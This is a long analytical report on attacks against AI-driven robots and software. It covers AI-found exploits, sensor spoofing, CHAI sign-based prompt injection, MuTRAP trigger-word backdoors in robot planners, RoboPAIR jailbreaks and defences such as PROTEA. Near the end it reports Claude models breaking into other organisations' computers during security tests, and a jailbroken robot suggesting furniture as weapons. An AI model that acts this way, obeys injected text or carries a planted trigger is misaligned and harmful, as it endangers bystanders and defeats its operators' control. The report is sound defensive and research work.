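Stronger evidence that expertise is becoming easier to obtain comes from work on ordinary software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly a month. In a separate scan of open-source projects, reviewers (mostly independent security firms) checked 1,752 findings the model had rated serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones.

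One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model built a working way to forge the certificates that servers use to prove their identity. A connected machine running the old version might therefore trust an impostor's server.

Finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model not specifically trained for security tasks, as better than its predecessor at finding flaws but far behind the company's more capable Mythos 5 at exploiting them. OpenAI has narrowed that gap with GPT-6 Cyber, which it trained for security work and released to approved users in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model produced working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, while an earlier OpenAI model produced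 166 in the same set-up. Both the Yarbo and Hookii robots run Linux, and the Hookii mower had outdated components with publicly known flaws.

Models can also carry out a whole break-in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes testing both models on a simulated company network without planting a route for them to find. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, at an estimated computing cost of $50. No security team defended the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

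The same methods also work on software for physical equipment. *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes a security specialist on four flaws that an AI research system found in 3 hours 49 minutes in a control system used at particle accelerators. The flaws had gone unnoticed for 14.5 to 31.5 years. Such facilities may leave their software unchanged for years because updating it means stopping experiments.

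None of these results came from a test on a consumer robot. Attacking one may also require buying the machine, extracting its firmware or standing within radio range. The companies also restrict the most capable models. The British institute switched off the safeguards for its tests, and SecurityWeek reports that the public version of Opus 5 blocks penetration testing and the creation of exploits. Even so, models that can do all this could probably guide a fairly inexperienced person through hacking a robot as badly protected as the Hookii mower.

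Cheaper attacks probably matter most for small makers, which become less likely to be overlooked as the cost of an attack falls. Few criminals would have spent a week breaking into a fleet of only 267 mowers. If a specialist charges $5,000 for that week, the attack costs about $19 per mower. At $50, the computing cost of the fastest run on the simulated network, it would cost about 19 cents per mower.

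### The same agents in the maker's hands

A maker can run such an agent on a robot before selling it. Unlike an outsider, the maker has the source code and design documents, and can change whatever it likes. A few hours of testing should catch flaws like the mower's open debugging service and default server login.

Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos Preview. OODA Loop's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports Mozilla's view that top human researchers could have found them all. If so, the benefit was finding so many at once, before an attacker did.

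Mayoral-Vilches cites contests between attacking and defending agents in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the defenders also had to keep services running and stop every intrusion. He also reports that an AI attacker achieved 75% of its goals against the Hookii mower, but only 8% when a defending agent was running on it. Alias Robotics makes that defender and ran the tests, so the result needs outside confirmation. He concedes that a defending agent adds to the attack surface of the machine it protects.

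Fixing flaws has not sped up nearly as much as finding them. By late May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, though many of the reports were still recent. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted only 202 fixes in the company's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings, and about 90% of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, whereas maintainers rated 51.3% as serious, and inflated ratings can waste a lot of maintainers' time.

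Robot makers may not want vulnerability reports. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried to contact all three companies, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions". The researchers then chose not to request entries in the public vulnerability catalogue, which they think does little to get flaws fixed. They may be right, but without entries owners will find it harder to learn that a machine is vulnerable or whether its maker has fixed it.

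European law will soon make it harder for makers to refuse in this way. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, they have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027 they must also have a process for handling reported flaws and supply security updates for a set period. Mayoral-Vilches objects that the law requires a product to be checked only once, at sale, although an AI agent may find a new flaw a week later. This is a fair criticism of the certificate, but makers must keep supplying updates after the sale.

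Hookii could change its server's default login in minutes without updating the mowers. Replacing the credentials that all the mowers share would be harder, because any mower still using the old ones would lose its connection when the server stopped accepting them. HOBOT would first have to secure its update process, because its window cleaner accepts unsigned data. The cleaner reaches HOBOT's cloud only through a phone app, so an owner who never opens the app may never receive the fix.

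## CHAI, 2026: misleading signs that redirect drones and cars

A person with a printed sign can sometimes redirect a machine whose software, passwords and network are all intact, whereas in the attacks described so far an intruder got into the machine or the servers behind it. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University demonstrated this on drones and cars controlled by vision-language models, which process images and text together. They released the study, CHAI (Command Hijacking against Embodied AI), in October 2025 and presented it at a conference in 2026.

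Older methods of deceiving sensors give the machine a false reading, whereas a CHAI sign is a real object that the machine reads correctly.

### Older attacks: false positions, sounds, laser returns and stickers

A drone that hovers by satellite navigation corrects any difference between its intended position and the one its receiver calculates. If false signals shift the calculated position 20 m to the east, the drone flies 20 m west to correct a nonexistent error. Slides from the South Korean university KAIST list a 2019 project, Tractor Beam, that hijacked consumer drones with false GPS signals and got around their fail-safe mode. The 2021 survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a GPS attack designed to make an autonomous vehicle leave its route.

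Some sounds can crash a drone by causing resonance in the tiny vibrating structure that its gyroscope uses to measure rotation. The flight controller then changes the rotor speeds to correct a rotation that is not happening. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 types of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. One of their two target drones crashed in all 20 trials, according to IBTimes UK. However, the speakers were on the drones, and the range of about 40 m given in Discover's *Sound Can Knock Drones Out of the Air* is an estimate for a very loud source.

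A lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses that bounce back from objects, so an attacker who sends extra pulses can make it detect false objects or miss real ones. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a 2019 case study in which a false object made Baidu's Apollo driving software brake from 43 km/h to zero in one second. That deceleration, 12 m/s², is more than most car tyres can achieve on a dry road, so the test was probably a simulation.

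Sato, Suzuki and colleagues provided better evidence in 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. They aimed lasers from the roadside at a self-driving test vehicle. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at no more than 5 km/h. In a second test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that was not there.

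They also hid a pedestrian from a lidar on a car travelling at 60 km/h, with at least 96% success until the car was 20 m away. A car at that speed needs roughly 20 m to stop if the brakes act instantly. With a half-second delay, a car that first detected someone in its lane at 20 m would still be moving at about 39 km/h when it reached them. In the test, the pedestrian stood beside the lane and no self-driving software controlled the car.

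Some newer lidars mark their own pulses so they can ignore others. Sato and colleagues adapted their attack to one of these lidars. At 60 km/h, the adapted attack hid the pedestrian every time at distances over 40 m. Between 20 and 30 m it succeeded about half the time, but the detection software missed the pedestrian about half the time there even without an attack.

An attacker may not need expensive laser equipment. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors costing about $60 to reflect a test vehicle's own laser pulses, which created a phantom obstacle and triggered emergency braking.

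An image classifier is software that sorts pictures into categories using patterns it has learned. An attacker can calculate a marking, such as a sticker, that makes it choose the wrong category. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers tested this without a moving vehicle by sticking two printed bars on a real speed-limit sign and photographing it from four distances. Four ordinary classifiers identified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, while versions trained with a new defence did so in 12.

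*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that physical attacks succeeded much less often overall against the sign-recognition systems in commercial cars than earlier research had suggested. The study also concerned recognition rather than how the cars moved.

### How the researchers designed the signs

Models that can read text can also be misled by it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recalls an early finding that a handwritten label on an object could make a model classify the object as whatever was written on the label. In a later test of 99 vision-language models, misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. CHAI uses text to change what the machine does, as well as what it recognises.

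The idea came from Maciej Buszko, a graduate student in Alvaro Cardenas's security course, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can place a sign in the camera's view, knows the machine's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the same model beforehand. The attacker cannot touch the machine or see the model's internals.

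Holding up a sign with a command on it often fails. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, the driving model correctly stopped despite a sign telling it to go ahead. When the researchers changed the sign's colours but kept the wording, the model chose to drive on. They therefore automated the search, using a language model to suggest phrases and an optimiser to choose the wording and colours together.

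The researchers looked for signs that would work on many images, because an attacker cannot know exactly where the camera will be. In the drone landing task, signs designed for a single view succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new images. A sign designed for several views succeeded on 71% of new images.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the same task, a poor phrase in optimised colours worked 6% of the time, a good phrase in plain colours about 26%, and a good phrase in optimised colours 73%. Cardenas says his team does not yet understand why appearance makes such a difference.

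### How often the signs worked

The researchers measured an attack success rate:

success rate = images on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output / all images tested

This counts decisions, not crashes. They tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks:

- A drone making an emergency landing had to choose an empty roof over a crowded one.
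- DriveLM, a research system for autonomous driving, had to choose an action from photographs of real streets.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a police car while the attacker put a false police label on a civilian one.

The researchers also put printed signs in front of a small robotic car. The table gives the success rates from the conference slides (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) for images they had not used to design the signs.

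| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, simulated images | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Driving, street photographs | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Police car search, simulated images | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

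The InternVL figures overstate the effect of the signs because the model often gave the attacker's chosen output even without one. In the driving task, it gave that output 33% of the time without a sign and 51% with one. If the signs never steered the model away from that output, they changed its answer in about (51 − 33)/(100 − 33) = 27% of the remaining cases. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 82%. Burbano and colleagues think the signs transferred to new images better with GPT-4o because it is better at recognising text. If so, improving a model's ability to read could make this problem worse.

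Burbano and colleagues compared CHAI with SceneTAP, an earlier method that designs misleading text for one particular image. On the images used to design the signs, CHAI succeeded against GPT-4o in 73% of landing cases and SceneTAP in 6%. They base their claim that CHAI is up to ten times as effective on this result. The gap was smaller in the police car search, where CHAI succeeded in 92% of cases and SceneTAP in 77%. SceneTAP is designed to make models misperceive a scene, which is most of what an attacker needs in that search.

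The researchers also tried a more traditional attack that uses a calculated pattern with no words. In the landing task, it worked 10% of the time when the pattern covered 5.5% of the image and 40% of the time when it covered 64%. They used a different model for this test, so the comparison with CHAI is rough.

Signs in Chinese, Spanish and mixed Spanish and English also made the driving model choose to turn left across an occupied crossing. An attacker could use such signs to hide a command from bystanders who read only English. The paper gives examples for these languages but no success rates. When the researchers added artificial rain to the images, the signs still worked in 63% to 80% of landing and police car cases. The robotic car tests covered good and poor lighting, but the paper does not give separate figures for each.

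### From a wrong decision to a wrong movement

The researchers placed a second vehicle directly ahead of the robotic car, so the correct command was to stop. They photographed the scene from the car's position with and without a printed sign. UC Santa Cruz says the attacks misled the AI into decisions such as crashing into another vehicle, but the rates in the table are for commands the AI gave in response to photographs, not for how often the car hit anything.

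The simulated drone landing provides better evidence of how signs affect movement. The drone flew towards two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it landed on the clear roof every time. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92% of runs, even as its height, viewing angle and lighting changed.

A successful attack on a driving model may not cause an accident. *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes attacks on the Alpamayo driving models in a simulation where each action affected what the car saw next. Successful attacks added only about three or four collisions, and the newer of the two models was more robust. Because the methods differed from CHAI's, this result is weak evidence of how many crashes a sign would cause, but it shows why a success rate for single decisions is a poor estimate of a crash rate.

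### Reading a sign and acting on it

CHAI uses signs that the model reads accurately, whereas a damaged stop sign can cause an accident, even without an attacker, because the car fails to recognise it. When GPT-4o controlled the robotic car, it identified the vehicle ahead, read the sign correctly and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It still gave the command to move forward, on the grounds that the sign suggested it was safe.

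As with the sign in the mower's garden, text that belongs to o acts as part of the instruction g. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) points out that the operator's own instruction remains unchanged, because the notice arrives with the data about the surroundings. An attacker does not need a jailbreak, because turning left or landing on a roof is an ordinary action that the model would not normally refuse.

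Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to separate reading from acting. They put printed notes in a robot arm's workspace, photographed it, and asked three models to plan where the arm should put plastic fruit. They then checked whether each model's explanation mentioned the note. The results fit a simple formula:

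P(attack succeeds) ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model follows it, given that it mentions it)

For GPT-4o this gives 0.351 × 0.767 ≈ 27%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.521 × 0.564 ≈ 29%, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B 0.242 × 0.207 ≈ 5%. Qwen was safer mostly because it seldom followed the notes that appeared in its explanations, and partly because notes appeared there less often. A model's explanation may omit things that influenced its answer, but the note appeared in the explanations for 99.9% of successful attacks, so the models had evidently read it.

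Notes that posed as an order from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers phrased the real task, while notes that only labelled a place never worked. Stating the sorting rule explicitly made both models more vulnerable overall, apparently because the notes could then replace that rule.

An attacker may also need less information than Burbano and colleagues assumed. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked models with printed text that they designed without knowing what the user had asked the model to do. They report success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation and over 80% with a camera-equipped ground vehicle.

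### Can a machine ignore the wrong signs?

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find and cover the writing in each image, and no attack succeeded. This defence suits a robot that sorts fruit, but a car has to read road signs. Burbano and colleagues add that some legitimate signs move, such as those held by people directing traffic around roadworks.

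Samarakoon and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore instructions in the scene, which cut successful attacks by 99% with Gemini but only 75% with GPT-4o. Under one version of the task, GPT-4o still followed some notes every time. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query cut successful attacks by 90% with Gemini and 85% with GPT-4o. An attacker can still keep trying different signs until one works.

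Another approach is to accept instructions only from authorised people. A household robot could take orders from the people who live there and treat every other voice or sign as information. Burbano and colleagues note that this fails on a public street or in a disaster area, where a machine may have to follow a stranger's directions. They want machines to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to their situation and task. That aim is sensible, but such judgment is much harder to test than a password check.

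Cross-checking sensors is more practical for preventing collisions. In *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026), the driver-assistance company Mobileye describes a braking decision based on a camera, a radar and a lidar, where the lidar reading breaks the tie if the camera and radar disagree. A sign that misleads the camera's software does not remove a pedestrian from the radar and lidar readings. Sato and colleagues are less confident in such systems as a defence against lasers, because researchers have found ways to attack each type of sensor and many self-driving vehicles depend heavily on lidar. They recommend that vehicles also detect the unusual pattern of an attack and slow down.

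A conventional collision-avoidance layer can apply the same principle beneath a language model. The layer ignores the model's reasons and blocks any command that would leave too little room to stop. With the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a car at 5 m/s with a delay of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s² needs

5 × 0.2 + 5²/(2 × 6) ≈ 3.1 m

If someone is 3 m ahead, the layer should already be braking, whatever the model reads on a sign. This works only if the layer has reliable distance readings and the model cannot switch it off.

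Such a layer would not stop every harmful order. A sign could send a car the wrong way down an empty one-way street, or a drone to a clear roof where a thief is waiting. A check for obstacles would allow both movements because nothing is in the way. The machine would also need to compare the order with a map, traffic rules and its original task.

Mobileye told Ismail that its cars would give less weight to a new sign if other vehicles had not followed it. That should help against a sign fixed to a post for several days, but probably less against one that somebody holds up for a few seconds, before other vehicles have driven past without following it.

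### How close these systems are to vehicles in service

The CHAI experiments tested no vehicles in commercial service. The driving task used a research system and photographs, the drones were simulated, and the physical car was a small laboratory robot. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the models available in late 2026.

A source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February 2026 that no production car yet relied on a vision-language model alone, and Mobileye said the attack would be a concern only for a vehicle that did. Both have an interest in reassuring the public, but their account fits what is known about the tested systems, which lacked the independent checks Mobileye describes. The risk would grow if carmakers gave these models more control and removed some of those checks.

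Drones may be more exposed because an owner who connects an off-the-shelf model to a drone controller may have no second system to check the model's choice of roof. Several commercial controllers already allow this, which is partly why Burbano and colleagues chose off-the-shelf models.

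## MuTRAP, 2025–2026: a hidden trigger in a robot's language model

The CHAI signs misled models that nobody had tampered with. An attacker can also plant a backdoor earlier, while someone is adapting a model for a particular robot, and activate it later with a chosen word. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted such a backdoor in the planning software of a household robot at Binghamton University. When they asked the robot to serve an apple and included the trigger word, it picked up a toy knife and used it against an artificial hand.

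### From a request to a list of actions

A robot with a language-model planner can take a request in ordinary words and work out the steps. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, gives the example of asking a robot to bring an apple to the cutting board and cut it. The model turns this into a list of steps, each made up of an action and an object: find the apple, put it on the board, find the knife, grab the knife, cut the apple.

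Other software then carries out the list. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation stage that converts each step into calls to the robot's control functions, and an execution stage that moves the motors and grippers. The robot's sensors report the result, and the model can revise the rest of the plan. In the notation used for the mower, the planner breaks the instruction g into smaller instructions, and the lower stages turn each one into commands u.

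The lower stages must check whether the robot can perform a step, but this doesn't establish whether it should. If the last step changes from "cut the apple" to "cut the hand", the robot still uses only actions that its maker has permitted and that it needs to make lunch.

A maker could forbid that particular step, but some harmful plans contain no step that looks harmful by itself. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same group, gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated chores in between. A maker could not list every bad combination. A robot with 10 actions and 50 objects has 10 × 50 = 500 possible steps, which allow 500⁶ (about 16 quadrillion) six-step plans. Most of these are nonsense, but nobody could sort the dangerous ones from the rest in advance. Whether a step is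 safe also depends on the surroundings. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in an open space but may be catastrophic near a cliff or a person.

### Where the backdoor sits

Robot developers often leave a large language model unchanged on a central server and adapt it to a kitchen or a hospital with a soft prompt, a small set of numbers that accompanies each request and steers the model's answer. In MuTRAP, the soft prompt holds a few hundred thousand numbers, less than 0.01% of the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model.

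The attacker trains the add-on to reduce a sum of two errors:

total error = error on ordinary requests + error on requests with a trigger

The first term compares the planner's output with the correct plan, and the second compares it with the attacker's harmful plan. Training therefore both preserves the robot's ordinary behaviour and adds the harmful behaviour. The model on the server stays clean, so its owner could inspect it thoroughly without finding the attack.

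To plant the trigger, an attacker must either supply the data used to train the add-on or control the training itself. A contractor who adapts planners for several robot makers would have that access, and someone who publishes a training dataset might too. The attacker does not need to touch the robot's hardware or change the central model, but someone must later get the trigger word into a spoken or written request.

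That second requirement makes the attack less practical, because a person who can give the robot requests might simply order it to do something harmful. Al Nahian and colleagues do not compare the backdoor with direct orders. Its main advantage for an attacker is probably concealment. The request contains an odd word but no harmful order, so a bystander or a text filter has little to flag. This is still hijacking because an outsider planted the behaviour, even though the robot's own planner produces the harmful plan.

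### How reliably the trigger worked

The researchers planted backdoors in planners built on seven openly available models, from GPT-2 Large to versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the planners on 5,000 examples of household activities and gave each two triggers. When a request contained a trigger, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100%.

The score gives partial credit. The harmful plan had three steps (find a knife, grab it, cut a hand), and a plan that stopped after two scored two thirds of a point. A score of 97.3% could therefore mean that as few as 92% of the plans included all three steps, which would still be a very reliable attack.

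Without a trigger, the planners scored 99.4% to 100% on a measure of how rarely harmful steps appeared. That measure doesn't show whether they did their jobs well, so the researchers also ran plans for six tasks, such as reading a book or turning on a light, in VirtualHome, a household simulator. Average success across the five models tested ranged from 37% to 69% before the attack and from 45% to 71% after it, so a buyer who looked at the averages would have had no reason to suspect anything. Results for individual tasks changed a lot in both directions. With Llama 2, for example, success at working on a computer fell from 97% to 62%, while success at watching television rose from 5% to 51%.

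The number of triggers matters because defenders may discover one of them. In tests on GPT-2 Large alone, the researchers planted 10 and then 20 triggers, and the least reliable trigger in each set had a success rate of about 98%. With triggers picked by hand or at random, the lowest success rate fell to about 85%. Unrelated words also set off the harmful behaviour in up to 72% of trials, which an owner would soon notice. With the researchers' own method of choosing triggers, the false trigger rate was 2.5% for 10 triggers and 1.6% for 20.

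Even those low rates might help a defender. If a tester added an unfamiliar word to each of 100 requests, and each had an independent 1.6% chance of setting off the backdoor, the chance of seeing at least one harmful plan would be 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ ≈ 80%. The trials may not be independent, and nobody has tried this on a MuTRAP planner, but reading 100 plans takes little time. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that multiple triggers would defeat existing detection tools, which tend to look for one dominant trigger, but they leave testing defences to later work.

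The researchers also gave a single planner two triggers. One led to the plan with the knife and the other to a plan to put a cat on a lit stove, and each scored 99.1%.

All seven models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers could not test proprietary ones. Larger models may well learn a backdoor just as easily, because it depends on ordinary training rather than a weakness in the model, but the study does not establish this.

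For the physical test, the researchers used a UR5e robot arm with a gripper on a wheeled base, and an overhead camera. They put toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and an artificial hand on a table. The robot found the apple and put it on the board, as it normally would, then took the knife and aimed the cut at the hand. The researchers describe one such run and do not say how many they tried. The run shows that a real robot can execute the plan, but the evidence that the backdoor works reliably comes from the text of the plans.

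### PROTEA: a second model that checks the plan

The same group's defence, PROTEA, uses a second language model to check the plan. The robot first supplies a description of its surroundings, which PROTEA reduces to the objects involved in the plan. The second model then checks each action in turn, along with the actions before it, and halts the plan if it classifies an action as malicious. Otherwise, another model query updates the description, so that later checks can take into account, for example, that a cup now contains bleach.

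In the published algorithm, the judge does not receive the user's request. This is useful because a trigger word in the request would never reach the judge.

To test PROTEA, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome and inserted harmful behaviours, either as a block or spread out among harmless steps. They compared the step-by-step check with showing the judge the whole plan at once. The results for three of the six judge models follow.

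| Judge model | Whole plan: harmful plans caught | Whole plan: alarms that were correct | Step by step: harmful plans caught | Step by step: alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

The step-by-step check did not catch more harmful plans with these models, and it raised many more false alarms. Judges that saw one action at a time flagged a robot for approaching a bin, or for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but harmless. The other three models were weaker judges. When shown the whole plan, Phi-4 caught 51% of harmful plans, Mixtral 53% and Llama 3.3 79%. The step-by-step check helped these three considerably, especially when the harmful actions were far apart.

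False alarms matter more in a home than in the test, because nearly all of a household robot's plans are harmless. If the test set contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless plans, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 7% of the harmless ones when it saw the whole plan and about 43% when it checked step by step. A robot that carries out 20 plans a day would then stop needlessly once or twice a day in the first case and eight or nine times in the second, and many owners would switch the check off.

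The step-by-step check is also slower because it needs two queries for each action, or about 20 for a ten-step plan, compared with one for the whole plan. Altaweel and colleagues report no timings, but at one second per query the robot would wait about 20 seconds. On these figures, a maker with a capable judge model should probably have it read the whole plan once.

The judges had most trouble with plans that disposed of something important, such as keys, a wallet or a phone. In one example the robot threw away a box with medicine inside it, and a judge had to remember what was in the box to see the harm. The researchers had a real robot carry out this plan to show that it was feasible, so the demonstration does not show PROTEA stopping a robot.

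PROTEA's published scores do not measure how often it would catch the attack in MuTRAP. None of the six categories of harm in the test involves cutting a person, and the harmful plans came from deliberate editing rather than from a planner with a backdoor. "Cut the hand" ought still to be an easy case, since the injury is explicit in a single step.

PROTEA also depends on the robot's description of its surroundings. If the vision software labels a hand as an apple, the plan will read "cut the apple", which contains nothing for the judge to flag.

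### Attacks on a model that nobody has altered

A jailbreak requires no access to the model's training, but the attacker has to get past the model's learned refusals. The best-known early example is RoboPAIR, from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used it on three systems: Nvidia's Dolphins, a research model for self-driving; a wheeled Jackal robot with a GPT-4o planner; and the Unitree Go2 robot dog, which then used GPT-3.5. The systems refused harmful requests when the researchers asked directly. With RoboPAIR, they complied, often on every attempt, including with requests to run into people or deliver a bomb.

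Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that this took only days, and that a jailbroken robot, when asked to find weapons, also suggested, without being prompted, that desks and chairs could be used to hit people. The Go2 result mattered most at the time because that robot was already on sale. Dolphins planned from short video clips, so no car moved.

Those rates describe models from 2024 and earlier, and they may also be based on too few trials. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, notes that the RoboPAIR tests used five attempts. In his own experiments, one attack on a DeepSeek model seemed to work every time after five runs, but it worked only 61% of the time over 100 runs. An attack with a 61% success rate will succeed in all five runs about 8% of the time (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08), so five successes in five runs are weak evidence that an attack always works.

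Later researchers used the language model to get into the robot's other systems. Once Qu and colleagues had root access, they could control the robot whether or not the model followed their instructions.

In August 2026, a team called BT6 attacked a Go2 at the Black Hat security conference using only the robot's camera and microphone. The robot ran on two of Google's Gemini Robotics models. Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian news article *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that phrases spoken nearby became part of the robot's context and could make its behaviour more aggressive. In the article, the instruction to run at someone and jump came from a QR code, although the headline says that the researchers just talked to the robot and it attacked a person. Antipov gives no success rates and does not say whether the robot hit anyone.

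BT6 also found that a separate command could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance. The team described cases in which earlier words led the robot to ignore, delay or reinterpret later orders. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a spoken order to stop the robot, because that order may go through the same model that an attacker has already misled.

Filters can block some of these attacks before the text reaches the model. In a June 2026 study, Dorzhiev simulated a small wheeled robot that was supposed to drive to one zone while injected text directed it to another. Across five models, three kinds of injection succeeded 83.5% of the time on average, and they succeeded every time against the largest Llama model. When he added a filter that checked for suspicious words and patterns and passed doubtful messages to a second model, it stopped every known injection.

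Dorzhiev next tried 19 disguised versions, 30 times each, and 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2%) succeeded. Two disguises accounted for all the successes, one working 30 times out of 30 and the other 28. The remaining 17 never worked, although three of them got past the filter, because the robot's model did not follow them. An attacker who finds one disguise that works can keep using it, so the overall percentage is a poor measure of how safe a robot would be against someone persistent. The second model never examined the two successful disguises because the first stage had already passed them as clean.

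The filter blocked none of 20 harmless commands, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. The filter also covered only text. When Dorzhiev fed the robot fake obstacle readings, it turned or stopped as he intended in all 90 runs. He acknowledges that an attacker with that access could also send commands straight to the motors.

A filter like this would probably do little against MuTRAP, because it checks for words that resemble an order to override the task, and a trigger doesn't have to resemble one.

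### Whether force limits and stop buttons would prevent the injury

The test used a toy knife and an artificial hand, so it does not show what the arm would have done to a real hand. Robots sold for work near people generally have a stop button and limits on force and speed, but Al Nahian and colleagues do not say which limits were active in their test. The hardware was not unusually dangerous, since the UR5e is a commercial arm that its maker sells for work alongside people.

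These protections would help in many cases. A speed limit of 0.25 m/s would give a person 1.2 seconds to move if the blade started 30 cm away. That is enough time for an alert adult who sees it coming, but may not be for someone who is looking elsewhere or cannot move quickly. A stop button works if somebody can reach it in time.

Force limits are a weaker defence once the robot holds a knife, because injury from a blade depends on pressure:

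pressure = force / contact area

Suppose the arm can push with at most 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object. A flat gripper pad of 1,000 mm² spreads that force to 0.1 newtons per square millimetre, which is uncomfortable at worst. A knife edge 50 mm long and 0.02 mm wide has a contact area of 1 mm², so the pressure is 1,000 times as high. Lowering the force limit enough to prevent skin cuts would also stop the robot from slicing an apple, and the force sensor cannot detect whether the blade is on an apple or skin.

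A separate sensor, like the collision-avoidance layer for cars, could stop the arm whenever a hand comes within reach of the knife, but then the robot couldn't slice food while someone helped at the same counter. The sensor also wouldn't prevent most of the harms in the PROTEA tests. A robot can pour detergent into a coffee machine or put paper on a hot stove with no more force than it uses to make breakfast, and with nobody's hand nearby.

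## Tempe, 2018, and Claude's break-ins, 2026: harm with no intruder in the machine

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). Nobody had tampered with the car. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests, and nobody had taken over those models either.

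### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software drove along mapped test routes, while an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. That night the car was travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s) on a dry, street-lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left, at a place with no crosswalk.

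The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an investigation by the US transport safety agency, reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed | How the software classified Herzberg | Path it predicted for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
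| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

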